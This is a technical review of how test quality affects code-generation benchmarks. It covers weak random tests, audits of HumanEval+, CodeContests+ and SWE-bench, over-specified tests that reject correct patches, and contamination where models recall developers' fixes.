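Random tests are particularly poor at exposing slow programs. In an example from He and colleagues, a program is given a tree, a network that branches out from a single root, and must add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks each path separately. Random trees are shallow, so for 100,000 nodes this takes on the order of a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes about five billion, and the program runs out of time. A random generator will almost never produce a chain, but someone who knows the naive method will immediately think of testing one.

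Test authors therefore combine several kinds of input. *AutoCode* (2025) uses every small case, large random and extreme cases, and cases designed to expose common mistakes. He and colleagues had a language model describe flawed solutions to each problem and then write code to generate inputs that would make those solutions fail. For problems with answers such as Yes and No, they also generated inputs for each answer separately, because random inputs might nearly always produce the same answer. For *AetherCode* (2025), 67 competitive programmers wrote tests to catch wrong solutions that the benchmark's creators had collected.

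Shi and colleagues' system goes further by reading the program it is trying to break. It can run the program on small inputs to confirm a suspected bug before building a large test. The language model writes only the input, and a trusted solution supplies the correct answer. With DeepSeek V3.2, the system broke 64.8% of a set of wrong programs that had passed weaker tests, but only 23.8% when the model answered without extended reasoning. Slow programs were harder to expose than incorrect ones in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), where GPT-4.1 exposed 42.0% of programs that gave wrong answers and 20.9% of those that exceeded the time limit.

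Generated tests can be invalid. If the jobs in a topological sort problem are guaranteed to have no circular dependencies, a correct program may crash or print nonsense on a test that contains one. For each problem in CodeContests, Wang and colleagues wrote a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the stated rules. Only 67.1% of the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests passed. People make this mistake too. One problem in the 2007 world finals of the main university programming contest had an incorrect test.

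### What larger test sets revealed

Li and colleagues published one of the first audits in 2022. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that a small version of their model had solved according to the tests, and read one passing program per problem. The share of these programs that were wrong was 60% in APPS, 30% in HumanEval and 62% in their own dataset, CodeContests. They then created more tests for CodeContests by altering existing inputs, keeping a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12 to 204, and the share of wrong programs fell to 4%. Another 42% gave correct answers but were too slow.

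These percentages come from small samples, and 4% is only two programs. They also describe a weak model that had up to a million attempts per problem, so wrong programs had many chances to pass. The percentage should be much lower for a strong model that usually succeeds on its first attempt.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) enlarged HumanEval from about 10 tests per task to 764. ChatGPT wrote around 30 inputs for each task, and their tool, EvalPlus, generated up to 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference answer supplied the correct output for each input. For example, the new tests exposed a bug in a ChatGPT function meant to return a sorted list of the items two lists share. The function sorted the items and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve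 their order. It had passed the original tests because the order happened to come out right for their inputs.

All but the weakest of the 26 models that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower on the new version, HumanEval+. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones.

| Model | Original tests | Added tests |
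|---|---|---|
| *HumanEval, 2023* | | |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| *Contest problems, 2026* | | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% |

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per task that were nearly as effective together, giving GPT-4 a score of 78.0%. Tests chosen only to execute every branch of the reference code were much less effective, giving GPT-4 a score of 86.0%. The most useful tests were those that had already caught wrong programs from other models.

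The project also found errors in the reference answers for 18 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. One, a function for validating dates, rejected December 31, 1999, because it was missing a pair of brackets. Such errors carry over into every added test. To reduce this risk, He and colleagues ran up to eight human solutions per problem and relied on outputs only when two of the solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

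Work on contest problems in 2025 confirmed that the choice of tests matters more than their number. Wang and colleagues replaced the tests in CodeContests with inputs from purpose-written generators and added validators and checkers to make CodeContests+. They counted the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. CodeContests+ had over 80% more such problems with an average of 25 tests per problem than the original had with 101. More tests still helped, since the count rose to almost twice the original's with 98 tests per problem. *OJBench* (2025) likewise found that every model's score fell as the number of tests increased.

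Shi and colleagues added inputs to CodeContests+ aimed at individual wrong programs that the official tests had already rejected. On 2,000 problems, the share of wrong programs rejected rose from about 85% to 96%, while the share of correct programs accepted barely changed. Part of this gain is due to the new inputs being aimed at those wrong programs. The models' scores are a more independent check, and they fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini went from 0.2 points behind Gemini 3.0 Flash to 0.2 points ahead. The drops are smaller than those on HumanEval in 2023, but CodeContests+ already had much better tests than HumanEval, so the difference doesn't show that newer models make fewer subtle errors.

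### Where these benchmarks stand in late 2026

Scores from the early papers are now mainly of historical interest. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval on the first attempt in 2021, and AlphaCode solved 34.2% of its contest problems with ten submissions each in 2022. Researchers still use HumanEval+ for controlled experiments. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, uses it to measure how the wording of a request affects the code.

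The strongest models solve nearly all the problems in parts of LiveCodeBench. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 LiveCodeBench problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder. With one submission per problem, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93. When scores are this high, a few grading errors can change the order of the models. Gao and colleagues corrected LiveCodeBench's grading in two ways before they computed their scores.

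One alternative is to leave the grading to the contest sites. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) calls robust test sets notoriously hard to build, so it relies on established online judges such as Codeforces. Researchers get the organizers' own tests and checkers, but each evaluation depends on an outside service. When He and colleagues used the same kind of judge to check their tests, they found it far too slow for training a model, which requires verdicts on very large numbers of programs.

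## Repository tests that accept wrong patches

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair existing software rather than write a stand-alone program. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. For each task, the agent submits a patch, and hidden tests from the project check it.

### An issue, a patch and two sets of tests

Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request). A developer responded with a pull request (a proposed set of edits), and the project merged it. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark keeps only merged pull requests that also changed the project's tests. The developer's code edits become the gold patch, and the test edits supply the hidden tests.

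The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. When the agent finishes, the grader adds the developer's test edits to the patched code and runs the test files that the pull request changed. It looks at two groups of tests:

- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. They check that a patch resolves the issue.
- *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after the gold patch. They are *regression tests*, which check that a patch hasn't broken something that used to work.

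A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups. Most research on these tests uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after 93 developers screened the original tasks for vague issues and unfair tests.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that a fail-to-pass test has only been shown to distinguish the buggy version of a program from the version with the developer's fix. An agent's patch creates a third version, and the developer had no particular reason to test for mistakes that the human fix doesn't make. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* likewise describes such tests as written to validate a specific change, which can also make them too strict.

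*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task in one issue was to change the output of `escape`, a function that makes text safe to display. Another function, `urlize`, has to undo that escaping before it processes web addresses, so the developer updated both. The agent Trae updated only `escape`, leaving `urlize` written for the old format. Its patch still passed because the developer's test checked only `escape`.

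### The PolyFit patch

A wrong patch for the plotting library seaborn shows how small the difference between a weak test and an adequate one can be. The library's `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the patch was meant to resolve an issue about handling missing values. Yu, Zhu and colleagues discovered the error and reported it in *UTBoost* (2025), and Zhu and colleagues reproduce the test and the patch.

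The test blanks out five whole rows of a table and fits a curve. It then deletes the blank rows, fits a second curve, and requires the two results to be identical. In each blank row, x and y are missing together. The patch, from IBM's agent SWE-1.0, begins roughly like this:

```
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The patch removes missing values from each column separately. This works in the test because both columns lose the same rows. If a row is missing only its x value, the columns end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error, although the issue required it to handle missing data.

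In a third and worse case, the data are (1, 10), (2, missing), (missing, 30) and (4, 40). The patch keeps 1, 2 and 4 from the first column and 10, 30 and 40 from the second. The lengths match, so the function fits a curve to (1, 10), (2, 30) and (4, 40), although (2, 30) was never in the data.

| Missing values | Effect of the wrong patch | In the original test |
|---|---|---|
| x and y in the same rows | Correct curve | Yes |
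| Only x | Error message | No |
| x in one row, y in another | Curve through a false point | No |

The test that Yu and colleagues added covers the second case, which is enough to reject this patch.

### Comparing the agent's patch with the human fix

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) investigated how common such patches are by examining all 877 patches that three agents had used to pass SWE-bench Verified tasks. The grader runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so they first ran all the project's test files. They ignored coding-style tests, and repeated the relevant tests 20 times with the gold patch to exclude flaky ones, which pass or fail at random.

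Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passes. The agents' success rates fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One of the failing patches made Django's encoding of old session data incompatible with the existing decoder. The project had a test that exposed the problem, but the grader didn't run the file containing it.

Wang and colleagues then built a tool, PatchDiff, to find errors that the project's own tests miss. It works in three steps:

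1. It runs the existing tests on both patched versions and records the chain of function calls that leads to the changed code. From these chains it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly.
2. For each function, it shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. It runs each new test 20 times on both versions. It keeps the test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

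PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues read a sample of 77 of these patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51, because the issue didn't specify what should happen in the situation the test created.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. In the algebra library SymPy, for instance, creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developer repaired the faulty check, but the agent disabled it whenever evaluation was off, so the library would accept points with imaginary coordinates.

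Wang and colleagues estimated from the sample that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which had inflated the agents' success rates by a little over 6 points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%. Vague issues therefore cause more uncertainty in the estimate than the sample size does.

### Extra tests and a faulty log parser

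UTBoost, the project that exposed the PolyFit error, generates new tests without using the agents' patches. GPT-4o receives the issue, the original tests and an outline of the repository. It selects the files, then the functions, then the lines where a new test belongs, and writes the test. UTBoost runs the new tests on the gold patch and on every agent's patch that passed the original tests, and flags any difference between their results for two of the authors to review.

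Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for the 26 such tasks in Verified, and 92 of these patches (15.7%) failed the new tests.

They also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results. It extracts each test's name and outcome from a text log, using a short parser written for each repository. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and a description with the outcome on the next. The parser then recorded the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Repairing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified, almost as many as the new tests did.

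Together, the two corrections changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led by 55.0% to 54.2% but afterwards shared first place at 53.6%. The 36 it found is a minimum, because UTBoost can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed and its model was much weaker than those in later studies.

### Tests aimed at plausible wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, found far more weak tests. GPT-5 first wrote new tests from the issue, the gold patch and the developer's tests. The project then used *program slicing* to find relevant lines that these tests didn't execute, and prompted the model for tests that reach them. Slicing starts at the changed lines and follows the dependencies in both directions. If a patch changes how a program calculates a discount, the slice includes the earlier lines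 that set the price and the later ones that use the discounted total.

A test can execute a line without checking its result, so the second stage tries altered patches against the tests. GPT-5 adds a subtle error to the gold patch, trying to produce a version that still passes. Language models vote three times on whether the altered patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the original. If a patch that behaves differently passes, the model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent patch fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

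The 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 had submitted 11,041 passing patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. Success rates fell by an average of 14.6 points, compared with 0.7 points when Yu and colleagues ran the UTBoost tests on the same agents. The top agent, a version of Trae, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place. The second-place agent dropped from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead.

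Most of this effect came from the simplest step, the first batch of tests, which lowered the average by 10.3 points. Slicing brought the total drop to 11.3 points, and the altered patches brought it to 14.6. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On a 150-task sample from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents had much lower success rates to begin with, the average fell by 16.5 points.

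*Probe to Generate* also alters the gold patch, but uses the altered versions to find weaknesses in the existing tests before writing new ones. Its tool, PROBE, applies fixed rules, such as replacing "equal" with "not equal" or skipping a loop, and also asks a language model for less mechanical changes. On 77% of the Verified tasks, at least one altered patch passed all the original tests. This is the share of tasks for which someone could construct a wrong patch that passes, and agents submit such patches much less often. Li and colleagues used the patches that passed to write 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, which reduced the success rates of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

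### Removing part of the reference patch

Benchmarks can have weak tests even when they don't inherit them from pull requests. DeepSWE's hand-written tests are intended to accept any implementation that provides the requested functionality. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) called these tests the strongest official verifiers they had examined, and checked them by deleting parts of the gold patches.

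A patch consists of hunks, each a block of neighboring edits. Zhang and colleagues removed one hunk at a time from each gold patch and graded what remained. They excluded 7 of the 113 tasks because the complete gold patch didn't reliably get full marks on their computers. On 36 of the other 106 tasks, at least one patch with a missing hunk still got full marks.

They consider such a patch incomplete because a hunk is missing, but some hunks may contain only explanations or tidying. When they removed single lines instead, patches got full marks on 50 tasks, and on at least 18 of those the missing line was only a comment or documentation. A whole hunk is less likely to be dispensable, so the 36 tasks are strong candidates for weak tests, but functionality may not be missing in every case.

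Zhang and colleagues got a better result for SWE-bench Verified when they removed one added line from the gold patch. This was possible for 131 of the 140 tasks they checked, and apart from two tasks with unstable results, the tests rejected every damaged patch. This is consistent with PROBE's 77%, because Zhang and colleagues tried only one deletion per task, and deleting a line often stops a program from working at all. PROBE made many small changes to each patch and needed only one to pass.

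### Are the new tests fair?

Apart from the DeepSWE experiment, these studies add tests or run more of them, but a new test can also be wrong. Its expected result usually comes from running the gold patch, so the test may require a detail that the developer chose arbitrarily. Correct patches do vary. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developer's text, and some changed a different part of the program.

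The main example in *SWE-ABS* shows that a rejection can be debatable. The issue was a request for Django to pass a database password through an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. Environment variables must be text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches passed the original test without doing this, but failed when a new test used a number as the password. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so the verdict depends on whether Django is supposed to accept them.

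Each study has some protection against false rejects:

- Wang and colleagues counted a PatchDiff difference as an error only after reading the patch. Two of the four patches they cleared had failed tests with inputs that the program was never meant to handle.
- For UTBoost, two authors examined each disagreement and had to agree that the original tests were at fault.
- SWE-ABS has a model remove details specific to the gold patch, and then loosens tests that reject equivalent patches. Its authors also inspected the results for all 500 tasks by hand.
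- PROBE rewrites the gold patch without changing its behavior, and discards any new test that a rewritten version fails. A language model then screens the tests that remain.

PROBE's check catches tests that depend on how the developer arranged the code. It is less likely to catch tests that depend on the developer's decisions about unspecified cases, because every rewritten version makes the same decisions. An agent's patch that handles one of these cases differently could still fail unfairly.

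The manual inspection for SWE-ABS is the best evidence of how well automatic safeguards work. After all the safeguards had run, 53 tasks still had over-specified tests. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests, and the 2,184 rejections include those made by the corrected versions. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing patches, and an average fall of 11.2 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on those tests. But the same team wrote the tests and judged their fairness, and a stricter reader might have objected to more of them, perhaps including the password test.

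Maintainers, the developers responsible for a project, can judge patches without new tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 already-merged human patches and accepted only 68% of them. METR scaled its scores by that figure to allow for inconsistent reviewing. The result isn't an estimate of false accepts, because maintainers could reject a patch for poor code quality even if it behaved correctly.

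## Repository tests that reject correct patches

Hidden tests can also fail a patch that resolves the issue. The developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, so they sometimes require things that aren't in the issue.

### Unstated details and unstated issues

Some over-specified tests require a particular implementation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of classes, and a user wanted the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the diagram should show something like `a : String`. The developer's solution included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports:

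```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention the name `get_annotation`. If an agent gives its helper another name, or adds the logic to an existing function, the test file's import fails and none of its tests run, so the patch fails even if its diagrams are correct.

Other tests check behavior described in a different issue. In SymPy, `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The developer's pull request fixed this and two other issues, and made the function work when *p* isn't prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the agent receives only the report about *x* = 0. OpenAI found that models often handled this case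 correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

A test can reject a correct patch over a trivial detail that the issue never stated. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes an issue in the astronomy library Astropy that requests an error message naming the missing columns, but the test accepts only the developer's exact sentence. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a similar case in a tool for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The tool's help text omitted one option, and adding it to the printed text solves the user's problem. However, the test requires the function `usage()` to return the text as a string, so a patch that leaves the function printing the text fails.

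Wang, Xu and He compared all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with their pull requests and found a mismatch in 68 (13.6%). In 12 of these, the pull request resolved several issues and the task described only one, as with `nthroot_mod`. Not every mismatch makes a correct patch fail. For example, the developer's own fix was sometimes incomplete. Mismatches were much more common among the hardest tasks. Of the 34 tasks that none of the 131 agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

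### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

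| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other serious problems | 5.1% |
| **Total with serious problems** | **59.4%** |

The 59.4% applies only to this set of hard tasks. Unfair tests make models fail, so a set chosen for its failures will contain an unusually high share of such tests. The flawed tasks number 82, or at least 16.4% of the full benchmark, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Some of those may also have over-specified tests, which o3 can pass every time if it happens to make the same choices as the developer. Every task in the benchmark had already passed the 2024 screening for unfair tests.

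Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, later had a language model inspect each task's instructions, environment and tests. The model was not shown OpenAI's post, but it also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks as seriously defective. Human reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 serious problems sampled from its findings on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the flagged tasks raised the average score by 9.9%, but this is weaker evidence, because removing any group of especially hard tasks would raise the average.

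### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro supplement the problem statement with written requirements and a description of new interfaces, so models should have fewer details to guess. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

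An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways:

- Agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and read the repository, where nearby code often settles a detail that the instructions leave open. This process judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
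- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarizes the two results as about 30%. Unlike the 59.4% from February, this is a share of the whole public benchmark, although OpenAI didn't review the 445 tasks that its filter had passed. The 30% figure also includes tasks with weak tests. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%.

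Some tests contradict the instructions. One task was to convert entries in a table of contents to Markdown, a simple text format. The instructions specify the exact spacing, with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The company called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

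### Finding over-specified tests with model judges

Reviews by several engineers per task are expensive to repeat for every benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, therefore tested whether language models can find over-specified tests by reading only the specification and the tests. They asked the models to imagine competent developers who know the repository but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. Would every correct patch that these developers might reasonably write pass the fail-to-pass tests? The answer is a score from 1 to 4:

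| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tests check what the specification describes |
| 2 | The tests add only what a careful reader would infer |
| 3 | The tests accept one of several valid results, such as an exact message |
| 4 | The tests check how the developer wrote the fix, such as an unmentioned function name |

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each task. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as over-specified only if both scores were at least 3.

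They measured the judges' accuracy on tasks with known answers. The over-specified tasks were ones that OpenAI's reviewers had excluded from SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and ones from SWE-Bench Pro that another team had repaired for the same reason. The fair tasks were ones from SWE-bench Verified that all the reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, with patches that differed from one another. They developed the prompt on 138 of these tasks and tested it on the other 206. In the test, the judges flagged 100 of 112 over-specified tasks (89%) and 4 of 94 fair ones (4%). Requiring the judges to agree reduced false positives, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the fair tasks.

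The judges flagged 117 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (35%) as over-specified. If the measured error rates applied to all of SWE-bench Verified, the judges would have missed about as many over-specified tasks as they flagged by mistake, so the true share would also be about 23%. However, those rates were measured on clear cases, and the judges may make more mistakes on borderline ones. The share for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from it that they knew to be fair.

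On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged SWE-bench Verified tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks are generally harder, but difficulty explains only part of the gap. Among tasks that reviewers expected an engineer to finish in under 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

### Loosening the tests

A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches are correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, then reran 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions. Each patch had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no regression tests. The model received the judges' findings and the gold patch, but none of the agents' patches. It could remove a test requirement only if the specification left that behavior open. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept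 both the gold patch and the agents' patches that had passed before.

Of the failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the new tests. But loosening any test, even a fair one, tends to let more patches through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and told the model to loosen one requirement even though the tests were fine. They also ran both groups of tasks with a prompt that left out the judges' findings and let the model leave the tests unchanged.

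| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen the tests, using the judges' findings | 61% of 2,186 |
| 79 not flagged | Loosen one requirement in any case | 29% of 417 |
| 108 flagged | Loosen the tests only if necessary, without the findings | 49% of 2,186 |
| 79 not flagged | Loosen the tests only if necessary, without the findings | 0% of 417 |

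The control implies that some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong. Five tasks supplied 96 of the control's 120 newly passing patches, and Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each. In four of the tasks, these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed patches that were correct. Subtracting 29% from it wouldn't give the true share, because the control forced the model to weaken tests that it would otherwise have left unchanged.

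The last two rows compare the groups under identical instructions, and the gap there is even larger. But Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the judges, so when it left the unflagged tests unchanged, it was partly repeating its earlier judgment.

One Django issue was a request to restore a length limit on the username field of a web form. The test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255, but many agents stored it as the text `'255'`. Both versions produce the same web page, so the test rejected correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu reran 23 failed patches for this task with a loosened version of the test, and 22 passed.

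In a second Pylint task, the issue was a request to store the program's data according to a standard that names the folder `~/.local/share/`. The hidden test requires a different folder, the one for cached files, and none of the top 30 submissions passed. All 30 passed the loosened test, which accepts the folder named in the issue. But the loosened test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which has no basis in the issue, so it could pass an incorrect patch.

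If all the newly passing patches counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would get credit for 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks, raising its success rate by 7 to 12 percentage points. Of the 30 submissions, 28 would change rank.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

The other way to repair an over-specified task is to add the missing requirement to the instructions. Dan and colleagues did this for SWE-Bench Pro V2. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and retired 89, for a total of 480 (66%).

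| Main defect | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading setup or environment decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% figure is much higher than OpenAI's estimate mainly because it includes 247 tasks with defects in the grading setup. Some scripts, for example, ran the tests for an entire repository and exhausted the available memory. The first two rows, which are closest to the problem of over-specified tests, cover 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark.

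Dan and colleagues used two automated audits to find defects. In the first, an agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. In the second, they ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two setups, and had a language model decide whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed. Some defects become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable patch and the tests reject it. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags.

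One such task was to extend the security scanner Vuls to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to use the name of an application's folder when the scanner couldn't read the application's name. Agents did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. None of the setups solved the task with the original instructions. After the engineers added to the instructions that the scanner should remove the `.app` ending, all five systems in a later comparison solved it.

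The instructions had to state every behavior that the gold patch adds and the tests check, but not how the developer implemented it. The engineers didn't change tests to match the instructions. If a test depended on how the developer had written the code, they retired the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. Leaving the tests unchanged avoids the main risk of loosening them, but longer instructions can tell the agent things it should work out itself. For example, the original instructions for one task in the email program Tutanota named the block of code to edit. The engineers replaced this with a description of the error that users of the code should receive.

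A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, checked each revised instruction by trying to solve the task from the new text. The revision entered the benchmark only if their patch passed the hidden tests. This *blind re-implementation* is a strong check that the instructions contain enough information. It is weaker evidence that the tests accept every correct patch, because each task received only one such attempt.

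On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9%, and the weakest of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 87.2%. So flaws in the tasks probably caused most of the strongest models' remaining failures on the old version. The new scores also reflect the more detailed instructions and the removal of 89 tasks, so the improvement doesn't measure false rejects alone. The second audit looked at failures by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so it was more likely to find defects that affected those two models.

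### When the model remembers the fix

SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, so a model may have seen the developer's fix during training. This is called *contamination*. It helps most on over-specified tasks, where the model may remember a detail that the tests require but the issue leaves out.

OpenAI found a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it solved the task. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

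Tests that reject correct patches can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models can solve every task in a benchmark, but the tests for 20% of the tasks require a detail that nobody could guess. A model that has memorized none of these details scores 80%, while one that has memorized half of them scores 90%. Both would score 100% with fair tests, so the ten-point lead comes entirely from memorization.

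To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least some tasks or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned the changed lines of the gold patch. GPT-5 had the gold patches while asking questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases.

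Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common this is. Experts showed a model each issue piece by piece, without the repository, and looked for information that the model could only have remembered. They found such evidence for more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with every model they tested. That figure includes weaker signs, such as naming the affected file, which a model familiar with the project might infer. The models recalled details of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of tasks.

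Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting some of it without changing its behavior. They also reworded the issues. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes didn't lower the success rate, so the disguise alone doesn't explain the drop. But the experiment doesn't separate over-specified tasks from fair ones, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from models failing to recall details like `edit_only`.

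Agents can pass an over-specified test without memorization, by guessing the developer's choice or inferring it from the surrounding code. Nearly all the top submissions passed the four supposedly fair tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, probably because most programmers would make the same choices. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the repository, and comparing models released at different times.

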